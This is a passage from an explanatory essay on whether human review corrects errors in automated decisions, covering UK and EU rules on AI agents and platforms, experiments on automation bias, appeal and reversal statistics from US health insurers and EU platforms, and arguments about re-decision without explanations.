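Businesses that use agents to deal with customers have their own duties. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a report, *Agentic AI and consumers*, and guidance for businesses. Black (2026), in *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*, explains that consumer protection law applies to an agent's conduct as it does to a person's, with fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the CMA expects regular human-led reviews of how agents perform, including how they handle refunds and complaints.

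Those reviews oversee the system, so they don't guarantee that a person will look at any particular complaint. Suppose the man had bought brand B and cancelled in time, but the sole trader's software refused him a refund. He could complain to her, and she should correct the mistake quickly. But she would owe him the money whatever she thought of the software's decision, so he wouldn't need her to exercise judgement in his favour.

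On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through the DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports its main message, that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy, which the DRCF had said before. Lewis Silkin lists questions the statement raises for businesses, including how consumers give an agent permission, how businesses disclose commercial interests behind the agent's recommendations, and how consumers can put things right. Disclosure might indirectly help a seller the agent passed over, but the questions about redress concern only consumers.

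Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta amended its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the ICO. Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that more detailed data protection guidance on agents is due in spring 2027.

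### What a supplier can demand from a platform

Sellers have some rights against the platforms they sell through, whether they are companies or sole traders. Under the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation, which covers services such as online marketplaces, a marketplace must state in its terms the main factors that determine its ranking, why they matter relative to others, and how payments can affect the ranking. It doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. Unless it is a small business, it must also run a free complaints system for sellers and answer each complaint individually in plain language.

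If the sole trader sold her kettles from Dublin through a marketplace, she could use this system to complain that the marketplace wasn't applying its stated ranking factors to her. The regulation doesn't expressly require a person to answer her, and it doesn't entitle her to a better position. In both Britain and the EU, she would also need to know that something was wrong, and ninth place wouldn't show that, because her kettle may just be less popular.

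The EU's Digital Services Act does require people to take part in appeals against online platforms' decisions. When a platform removes a listing, restricts its visibility or suspends a seller for illegal content or a breach of its rules, the seller has at least six months to appeal to the platform. Article 20(6) prohibits the platform from deciding these appeals solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise them. The smallest platforms are exempt. Supervision could in practice mean less than a fresh decision by a person. But the seller doesn't have to prove a significant effect on her life, and she has the right to appeal whether or not she trades as a company.

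Neither law fits the kettle sale well. The 2019 platform-to-business regulation covers marketplaces that have contracts with sellers, and the sole trader with the small website has no contract with the provider of the man's agent. The regulation's ranking rules also apply to search engines. An agent that searches the web resembles a search engine, but it isn't settled whether it counts as one. The Digital Services Act's right of appeal concerns enforcement against a seller, and the agent bought brand A without penalising brand B. Sellers who sign up with an agent's provider to take orders through its checkout would have a better argument under the platform-to-business regulation.

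That argument may soon be unavailable. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would repeal parts of the regulation. Like the proposed changes to Article 22, the repeal can't take effect until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

| Who is affected | Who can call a human | Whose human it is | What that human can change |
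|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant refused by the letting firm's model | The tenant | The letting firm's | The refusal, if the flat is still free |
| Tenant refused because of a referencing company's score (EU) | The tenant, if the firm relies heavily on the score | The referencing company's | The score, but not the letting firm's answer |
| Man whose agent bought the wrong kettle | He acts for himself | None needed | He can reject the purchase if the agent asks first, and usually cancel within 14 days of delivery |
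| Man refused a refund by the seller's software | He can complain, but probably has no right to human intervention | The seller's | The refusal; if he cancelled in time, the seller owes the refund anyway |
| Sole trader who lost one sale to another brand | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Sole trader shut out by an agent because of a trust score | Possibly the sole trader | The agent's provider's, or the scoring company's | The score or the exclusion, but not past sales |
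| Company shut out in the same way | Nobody under data protection law | None | Nothing |
| Sole trader or company whose listing a platform removes or restricts for breaking its rules (EU) | The seller | The platform's | The removal or restriction |
| Sole trader or company ranked low by a marketplace (EU) | The seller can complain, but the law doesn't expressly promise a human | The marketplace's, if it uses one | Errors in how the marketplace applied its ranking factors |

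## Whether human re-decision corrects errors

The law lets the tenant ask for a review by a person who can reverse the decision to refuse her. This corrects a mistake only if she asks for the review and the reviewer sees that the model was wrong. Experiments and field studies have tested how well reviewers catch such mistakes, and records of appeals show that few people ask for a review.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of British organisations that use AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and checking outputs does not guarantee that they catch errors.

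### When agreeing with the machine is a mistake

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should not. It leads to what *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) calls commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking account of information that contradicts it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes trust it too little.

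The words "when they should not" matter because agreeing with a machine is often sensible. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 refusals by the letting firm's model are wrong. An employee who read all 1,000 files without seeing the model's verdicts would disagree with 56 of the 80 wrong refusals, and also with 92 of the 920 right ones. Accepting every refusal would leave 80 errors. Following her own judgement every time would result in 116, because she would leave 24 wrong refusals in place and overturn 92 right ones. When she and the model disagree, the model is right in 92 cases out of 148, so a reviewer with only a general impression of the file would do better to defer.

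The case is different if the reviewer has specific evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model's output includes the claim that the tenant never made up the missing rent, but the bank statements show a double payment the next month. The reviewer can see the error without knowing how often the model is right in general, and accepting the refusal would be automation bias. To show automation bias, researchers therefore need cases in which the system was wrong and the reviewer could have known, not just a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the system.

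The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, providers will have to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of that bias. A warning doesn't change a screen that displays the system's verdict in large type above the evidence, or a workload that leaves two minutes for each file.

### Professionals with an AI adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a biased system. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants.

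The applicants came from a pool of 528 real people who had already done two tasks. In one, which stood for job performance, they worked out as many sums of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, which stood for repaying a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose well.

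About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the others got recommendations from one of two AI systems. Both systems used the applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" system also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a grade for every characteristic, such as two minus signs next to a woman's gender.

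The professionals followed the "fair" system and the generic one equally often, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, although Gaudeul and colleagues had no separate test set and accept that this may make the systems look better than they were. They conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

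The recommendations nevertheless changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. So reviewers can reject a large share of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because a slight push in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. A firm can't show that its reviewers correct errors just by showing that they often disagree with the model.

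The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant also influenced their decisions, by about the same amount in all three groups. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. If that were the main pattern, the influence of preferences would probably differ between systems.

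The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation. The person who reviews the tenant's refusal may be in the same position. If her manager has told her to avoid any risk of arrears, she may treat the missing month much as the model did.

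This experiment differs from human re-decision because the professionals got advice before deciding, nobody had complained, and the professionals had no facts about the applicants that the systems lacked. A reviewer who hears from a refused applicant usually has more information than these professionals did.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen proposed three tests for people who decide with an algorithm's help, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, judge its accuracy and their own well enough to know when to rely on it, and use it without bias over race, gender and similar traits. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, online workers used risk scores to make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial. The workers consistently passed only the first test. They couldn't tell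 how accurate the scores were and didn't rely more on better ones.

People could become more accurate without learning when to trust the score, because a score that is usually better than an untrained person's guess will raise her average accuracy even if she repeats all its mistakes. Human re-decision protects the tenant only if the person catches those mistakes.

### Call screeners who had the right records

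The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where workers decide which calls a social worker should investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied these workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A tool gave the workers a risk score for each call, but some scores were wrong because a fault miscalculated some of the inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare. The researchers could work out the correct scores and compare how workers treated calls with right and wrong scores.

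Among calls with the same displayed score, the workers were more likely to send one for investigation if the score was too low than if it was correct. They seem to have had good reasons, because social workers went on to open a case for more than half of the investigated calls whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher.

*The State of AI Ethics Report* attributes this partly to the workers' access to the correct information in other data systems. A worker who read in the records that a family had several earlier referrals could treat the call as serious whatever score the tool displayed, without knowing that the score was faulty or why.

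The share of investigated families who got a new case or already had an open one also rose, from 37% before the county introduced the tool to 44% afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because the county did not introduce the tool at random and something else may have changed at the same time. The figures also don't separate the tool's contribution from the workers'. And a social worker's decision to open a case is itself a human judgement, so it can't prove that the call screener was right.

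The hotline workers made the first decision themselves, with a score to help them. The letting firm's reviewer starts from a refusal the firm has already sent, which may make her more reluctant to change it. She can still have the same advantage as the hotline workers if the firm gives her the tenant's original documents. If she gets only the model's summary, she can't find a fact that the model missed.

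### Whether an explanation helps the reviewer

These studies give little reason to think that showing reviewers an explanation helps them correct errors. In one version of Green and Chen's experiments, participants saw an explanation of what had raised or lowered each risk score and still could not judge the score's accuracy. The hotline workers, who did well, relied on records rather than an explanation of the score.

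In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who had an AI adviser also saw its grades for each characteristic, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the grades. But the grades made the generic system's discrimination visible, and the professionals still followed that system as often as the fair one. A reviewer may see from an explanation what is wrong with a recommendation and still follow it.

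An explanation could also make errors harder to catch, because it draws the reviewer's attention to the facts it cites, and many errors come from facts it leaves out. Suppose the model's reasoning cites a month with no rent. The reviewer finds that month in the bank statements, concludes that the reasoning is sound, and upholds the refusal. But the mistake was ignoring the letter about the landlord's change of bank, which the reasoning never mentioned.

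The reviewer would benefit more from a specific claim she can check, like the entries in a form for fixed rules, than from "The tenant poses a risk of arrears", which she can only agree or disagree with. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI selectively, depending on whether it supported their existing beliefs. A reviewer who distrusts applicants with irregular payments would then find the model's reasoning persuasive merely because it confirmed her distrust.

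A language model's prose may influence reviewers more than the plus and minus signs in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Mayne and colleagues found misleading explanations, and Salvi and colleagues tested chatbot sales talk. Both studies suggest that fluent text can steer a reader, whether a person or another model. But nobody in either study reviewed a decision, so neither measured how often reviewers uphold a wrong refusal because its explanation reads well. The risk seems greatest when the explanation is unfaithful, because the reviewer then checks reasons that did not cause the decision.

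### Deciding before seeing the verdict

A firm could ask the reviewer to read the file and write down her own decision before she opens the model's output. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used this order in its experiment. Participants first predicted a person's risk themselves, then saw the algorithm's prediction in every case, some cases or none, depending on the version of the experiment.

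In the version where participants always saw the algorithm's prediction, it was more accurate than their own first prediction in 42% of cases. The other 58% include ties, because both predictions used steps of 10 percentage points. So in most cases the advice could not have improved on the person's first prediction, and in some it could have done harm. The paper proposes a system that uses the first prediction to decide whether to offer advice, and reports that people made better decisions with it than when they always got advice.

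This evidence supports giving advice selectively more than it supports deciding first. In one version of Green and Chen's study, people made a prediction before they saw the score, and they were no better at judging the score's accuracy than the other participants. Deciding first still produces a useful record. If a reviewer wrote "accept" and changed it to "refuse" after reading the model's reasoning, her manager can ask what changed her mind. If the reviewer changes her decision this way in most cases, the firm has reason to think her reviews add little.

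The method also has a drawback, because a person who has written down a decision may feel committed to it. In the example above, a reviewer who always kept to her own view made 116 errors, while the model made 80. When she and the model disagree, she should reread the file rather than automatically accept either decision.

On an appeal, the reviewer already knows the original decision, because only people the firm has refused ask for a re-decision. A large firm could mix the tenant's file with new applications and give them all to someone who doesn't know which ones the model has seen. A small firm with one flat to let would find that difficult, but it could still withhold the model's reasoning from the reviewer until she had decided.

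### Appeals against American health insurers

Outside experiments, most of the evidence about reviews comes from counts of appeals. Some of the best figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans get their public health insurance. Almost all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

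KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, insurers overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. This figure covers only the six largest insurers and only standard, non-urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, so the 11.5% from 2024 is still the latest appeal rate.

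It is tempting to conclude from the 2024 figures that about 80% of refusals were wrong. But 11.5% of refusals led to an appeal and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed

$$0.115 \times 0.807 \approx 0.093$$

or about 9.3% of all refusals. They upheld another 2.2%, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. Even if every reversal corrected an error and every upheld refusal was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the others were right, to 97.8%, if all the others were wrong.

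Some people probably appeal only when they have a strong case, but others don't appeal because they are too ill, don't know that they can, or believe a false reason for the refusal. The lack of an appeal therefore doesn't show that the refusal was right. The figures for individual insurers don't show a simple link between appeal rates and reversal rates either. If only people with the clearest cases appealed, insurers with few appeals would tend to have high reversal rates. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed just 1.6% of refusals in 2024, but Kaiser had the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its refusals may be of a different kind.

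A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the required documents. Similarly, if the reviewer accepts the tenant because of the signed confirmation from her old landlord, the firm will count a reversal, although the model never had that document. She gets the flat either way, but an analyst assessing the model should count reversals based on new evidence separately from those that correct an error on the original evidence.

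The rules of an appeal may also affect how often refusals are overturned. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other kinds of American health plan have no such automatic review, and their insurers overturned a smaller share of appealed refusals in 2025. The share was 47% in managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. According to KFF, a government watchdog has suggested that the prospect of outside review may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to look more carefully at appeals. This is only a possible explanation, because patients and treatments differ across the three kinds of plan. If it is right, a firm could improve its reviews by having someone else check the refusals that its reviewers uphold.

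None of these figures separates automated decisions from human ones. Insurers use AI in reviewing some requests, but they report AI and staff refusals together. A high reversal rate could therefore reflect poor software, poor human decisions or missing paperwork.

### Complaints against online platforms

Appeals are much more numerous under the EU's Digital Services Act, which opens them to ordinary users as well as sellers. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them.

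In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed itself in 93.5% of the complaints it decided, TikTok in 46.2% and YouTube in 9.6%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes, so the 39.1% excludes them.

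Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", but it is a poor substitute because the same rate can have several causes. SHEIN's figure could mean that it removes products carelessly, that it readily corrects its mistakes, or that sellers complain only when they are sure to win. YouTube's could mean that its decisions are accurate or that its reviewers are unsympathetic. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions across platforms for plainly unfounded complaints, which may affect who complains and how often they succeed.

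Users whose appeal to a platform fails can go to an independent dispute body, where reversal rates are even harder to interpret. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), its staff reviewed the content in only 28% of the cases it decided in the year to March 2026, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 72% of cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default.

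| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, without review | 7,378 | 72% |

Counting the default decisions as reversals would give a rate of 88% from the same data. This may help explain why Maynard found that 85.5% of out-of-court disputes went against the platform, while the European Commission reports 52% for the first half of 2025. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that another dispute body, User Rights, judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded.

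A default decision by Appeals Centre Europe may not correct anything, because nobody has established whether the platform was wrong and the Centre's decisions don't bind the platform. The Centre still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. Most default decisions concern suspended accounts, which users complained about most. In the fewer than 150 suspension cases the Centre could review, it sided with the user only 35% of the time.

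It is also hard to tell how many of the original decisions a machine took alone. Platforms have to send the EU a statement of reasons for each moderation action. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million of these statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 and found problems with the data from all eight. Earlier research they cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed extensive use of solely automated moderation in their summary reports, but recorded actions that were not fully automated in their individual statements. Until the two sources agree, nobody can use them to calculate how often human reviewers reverse a machine's decision.

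### How many errors an appeal corrects

An invented example shows how little a high success rate can mean. A system refuses 10,000 people, and 800 of the refusals are wrong. Of those 800 people, 5% appeal, which makes 40, and 70% of the 40 succeed. The reviewers therefore correct 28 errors. That is

$$\frac{28}{800} = 0.05 \times 0.70 = 3.5\%$$

of the errors, and the other 772 people remain wrongly refused.

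The reversal rate that the firm could publish also depends on how many of the 9,200 people who were correctly refused appeal. If none of them do, the rate is 70%. If 1% of them do, there are 92 more appeals, and if one in ten of those succeeds by mistake, the firm reverses about 37 of 132 appealed refusals, or 28%. In both cases 8% of all refusals were wrong and the reviewers corrected 3.5% of those errors, but a reader could not work out either figure from the reversal rate alone.

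The model is wrong in 8% of all refusals, but in 40 of the 132 that were appealed, or 30%. The reviewer in the earlier example objected to 70% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. When she checked files at random, she was usually mistaken when she disagreed with the model, but on these appeals she would be right about three times out of four. If she has got used to deferring to the model in routine checks, she needs to stop doing so on appeals.

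An explanation given to refused people could mainly change the percentage who appeal, while one given to reviewers could change the percentage of appeals that succeed. The table shows some possibilities, all with invented numbers.

| What changes | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Appeals by them that succeed | Errors corrected | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 70% | 28 | 3.5% |
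| A useful explanation leads twice as many to appeal | 10% | 70% | 56 | 7% |
| A convincing but false explanation halves the number who appeal | 2.5% | 70% | 14 | 1.75% |
| An explanation makes reviewers readier to uphold refusals | 5% | 50% | 20 | 2.5% |
| Reviewers recognise every error | 5% | 100% | 40 | 5% |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 760 errors uncorrected, because they only see the cases that people appeal. If reviewers recognise 70% of errors, more than 70% of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal for the firm to correct half its mistakes. When so few people appeal, helping people who were refused recognise a wrong decision could correct more errors than better reviewing would.

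An explanation can prompt an applicant to appeal if it contains something she knows to be false, such as that she never paid back missed rent. If she reads only that her application was unsuccessful, she may assume that somebody else earned more. A false reason that sounds right, such as her income, could discourage her from appealing at all. The ICO lists insufficient explanation and unclear ways to challenge a decision among the barriers to contesting outcomes, but it doesn't estimate how many more people would appeal without them.

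More appeals also give reviewers more work. If an explanation led 10% of rightly refused people to appeal, reviewers would have 920 extra files, and they might spend so little time on each that they caught a smaller share of the errors. If twice as many wrongly refused people appealed but each was half as likely to succeed, the number of corrected errors would stay at 28.

For the sole trader who lost the kettle sale, the first percentage is zero because she doesn't know there was a decision to question, so the quality of the reviewer makes no difference to her. The buyer can return a kettle that leaks, but he won't return a working one just because the agent overlooked a better one.

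The firm could reach people who never appeal by reviewing refusals at random. A sample of 200 should contain about 16 wrong refusals, which would put the error rate at roughly 4% to 12%. But the reviewer from the earlier example would object to about 30 refusals, including 18 that were correct. The firm would need a second, more careful reading before it could use her count to estimate the error rate.

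## Whether re-decision without an explanation is a meaningful safeguard

Human re-decision is a weak safeguard at best, because few of the people a system wrongly refuses reach a reviewer, and reviewers miss some of the errors that do reach them. Some would call it worthless when the refusal can't be explained, for example when a letting firm can't tell a tenant why its model refused her.

### What a safeguard is for

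A review can do four things. It can correct the outcome, so that the tenant gets the flat. It can give her a hearing, which she may value even if she loses. It can make a member of staff answerable, because they have now made the decision and have to defend it. It can also prevent the next error, if the firm learns from her case that its model mishandles late rent.

Re-decision can give an applicant a hearing, correct a wrong outcome or make someone defend the decision, and a firm can achieve one of these without the others. If someone phones a refused applicant, listens for twenty minutes and upholds the refusal without opening her bank statements, she gets a hearing but no correction. If the firm reverses every refusal that anyone complains about, it corrects many outcomes, but nobody has to defend a decision and the model keeps making the same mistakes.

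The value of a hearing is the most disputed of the four. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that taking part is valuable enough in itself to justify a right to a human decision-maker when the state uses predictive software to decide about bail or benefits. A hurried official who goes through a stranger's failings can be more humiliating than a machine, and Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be little more than "an aesthetic preference". He may be right about many benefits offices, but the tenant can choose not to ask for a review if she dreads the conversation.

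### The argument that the right is empty

The argument against re-decision without an explanation has three premises:

1. People can't tell whether to object to a decision unless they know the ground for it.
2. A reviewer can't correct a fault that is hidden from her.
3. Reviewing cases one by one leaves a faulty system in place.

Even if all three premises are true, a right to human re-decision without an explanation could still get the tenant a hearing from someone who has to defend the result. The conclusion that such a right is empty is therefore a little too strong. But that hearing alone would be little comfort to someone who needs a home, so the premises matter.

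### Knowing whether to object

BEUC calls an explanation the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes and seek redress. *Challenging the Machine*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, defines being able to contest a government decision as knowing the reason for it and having a chance to challenge it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which a decision is contestable if the person affected gets enough information on which to base a demand that the decision-maker revoke it.

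People often know that a decision is wrong without knowing how it was made. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the example of a student whose school accuses her of cheating. If she didn't cheat, she knows the accusation is false, however the school reached it. A tenant who is refused a lease because of a prediction that she won't pay is in a weaker position. Even if she knows she paid last year's rent, nobody can know yet that she will pay next year's. A job applicant is in a weaker position still, since she hasn't seen the other CVs.

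The tenant may also be able to object easily and without any grounds, by pressing a button in the refusal email to request a review. Huang and Grote point out that contesting a decision, as they define it, requires the person affected to find the error. A right to a fresh decision moves most of that burden to the reviewer, who has to read the file whether or not the tenant has found an error.

The tenant can easily request a re-decision without giving a ground, but such a request is harder to win. If she doesn't know that the missing month could matter, she won't think to send her old landlord's confirmation, and the reviewer will have only the data the model had. So the first premise is correct that she needs some information. But she could learn what to send from a copy of the data the firm used and a list of the criteria it applies, and the firm can give her both without knowing why the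 model refused her.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes explanations from evidence. A loan applicant who is told she has "insufficient credit history" has an explanation, but no evidence she can use to check it or compare herself with other applicants. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions and sorted them by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

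The gap is striking but, as Stewart accepts, it is weak evidence of cause. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to get documents. Stewart also did all the coding himself. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close to counting them as having a good case. The six challengers who had full access and still lost were all suing online platforms, which American law shields from many such claims whatever the evidence.

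Both papers suggest letting people test the system themselves. Huang and Grote would allow a limited number of queries, and Stewart proposes a right to submit changed inputs and see whether the outcome changes. This suits a scorecard better than a generative model. In the earlier example, the model refuses the tenant's file in 60 runs out of 100, and the same file without the missing month in 10. If she tries each version once, the chance that she sees a refusal and then an acceptance is

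$$0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$$

so nearly half the time she would learn nothing or get the wrong idea. She would need dozens of queries, or the firm could run them and tell her the two rates.

### Finding a fault the reviewer cannot see

Whether the second premise holds depends on the reviewer's task. A reviewer who must repair the model's reasoning has to know what it was, but one who must decide the case again can disregard it.

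Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions help to show why. Suppose for simplicity that the firm's model estimates the probability that an applicant will pay her rent, and that the firm accepts her if the estimate is high enough. The decision is then

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means acceptance, $\tilde x$ is what the firm has on record about her, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tau$ is how sure the firm wants to be. The decision that her circumstances warrant uses the true facts $x$ and the true probability $p$ instead. A refusal can therefore go wrong because the record is false or because the estimate is bad.

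A reviewer who makes the decision again from scratch replaces the model's estimate $\hat p$ with her own judgement. She needs the right facts and a clear idea of $\tau$, the level of risk the firm accepts. She doesn't need to know how the model got its estimate, because she isn't going to use it. Debevoise makes a similar point about medicine, where a doctor can diagnose and treat an infection even though nobody can trace every cell and virus involved.

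Huq retells a case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which the important question was whether an automated flag was true of the person flagged. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result and found that the system had flagged Taylor in error.

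Explanations often don't give a reviewer enough reason to reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a borrower who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some applicants like her, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards: a false entry in the record, a neglected fact that overrides the rest, and a conflicting prediction from an equally good model. The tenant's letter about her landlord's change of bank is the second kind. None of the three requires an explanation of the model's reasoning, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to them.

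An explanation can make a reviewer worse at catching errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanation of its answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

The premise does hold for faults that a fresh reading of the file doesn't correct. If a referencing company's database wrongly lists an eviction, the reviewer will repeat the model's mistake unless she can check the source data. If the firm never decided how much risk it accepts, she needs criteria, because otherwise she has to invent a threshold $\tau$, perhaps a different one for each applicant. If she shares the model's prejudice against people with spelling mistakes, she will repeat that too, and she may not notice. Of these faults, a faithful explanation of the model might reveal only the shared prejudice, and a test of many files would probably show it more clearly.

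A human reviewer doesn't need the model's reasons in order to give her own. If she refuses a tenant because two months' rent is still outstanding, the tenant can dispute that reason, although it doesn't explain the model's original refusal. As with any human decision, her stated reason may not be the real cause, but she can be held to it in the next case.

### What stays in place after a review

The third premise is the hardest to deny, because even if a reviewer gives the tenant the flat, the model will treat the next person with a late payment as it treated her. Huq emphasizes this point when he compares individual reviews to retail. He would rather spend the money on testing the whole system, because correcting individual errors may delay the improvement that would prevent them.

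Like re-decision, an explanation given to one person leaves the system in place. The tenant could receive a perfect account of her refusal, and nothing would change for anyone else unless somebody at the firm acted on it. This shared limit is a reason to want more than individual safeguards, but it hardly shows that re-decision needs an explanation in particular.

Audits of many decisions can find patterns that no single explanation would contain. Stewart describes a case that the American employment regulator, the EEOC, brought against iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000 in 2023. The regulator could compare the results of many applicants, so it could show that the company's hiring software systematically filtered out older ones. A rejected applicant with only her own result could have suspected this but not shown it.

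Audits have a blind spot, though, which is the rare fault. Suppose that one refusal in 1,000 goes wrong because a landlord changed banks. An auditor who reads 200 refusals at random has a chance of

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

of seeing even one such case, and might not recognise it if she did. The tenant knows about it already. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error, and a rare fault with an obvious victim is where this seems most likely.

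An audit also comes too late for the person already refused. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals focus on governing whole systems, and argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. They draw on due process, the principle that people are entitled to fair procedures when an authority makes decisions about them. Huq's case for testing systems is more convincing than his claim that individual review is a poor use of money, because a firm that reviews complaints properly also collects test cases.

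### Five cases

The tenant's case is the strongest one for re-decision. Her file is complete, staff can check the facts in it, and the result concerns only her and the flat. If the flat is still free, the reviewer can correct the refusal without an explanation of the model's reasoning. Once the flat is no longer available, an explanation can't get it back for her, though it might help her when she applies for another.

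Suppose a firm's model ranks 1,000 applicants for a job and the firm interviews the top ten. One applicant comes 340th and asks for a human to look again. The reviewer reads her CV and thinks she could do the job, but so could several hundred others. Comparing her with the ten on the shortlist takes less than an hour, but even if she seems better than the tenth, the 329 people ranked between them haven't had a second look. Reading all 1,000 CVs at five minutes each would take 83 hours, which is the work the firm bought the model to avoid.

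The reviewer can still correct facts. If the system failed to record an applicant's degree, the firm can fix the entry, rank everyone again and interview her as an eleventh candidate if she now belongs near the top. A move of a few places could be chance, given how much shortlists vary between runs. Apart from such corrections, her case can't be re-decided on its own. Explanations have a related weakness. Huang and Grote give the example of an applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview. That would be true against this year's applicants, but next year's may all have two internships.

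In the third case, a bank's software has frozen a customer's account because an outside company flagged it for suspected fraud. The company pools data from many banks and doesn't show it to the bank's staff. The customer tells the reviewer that the large payment he received was for his car. She can check that he sold a car, but she can't tell whether the payment caused the flag or whether the company knows of something worse. She therefore has to either defer to the flag and keep the account frozen or unfreeze it on a guess.

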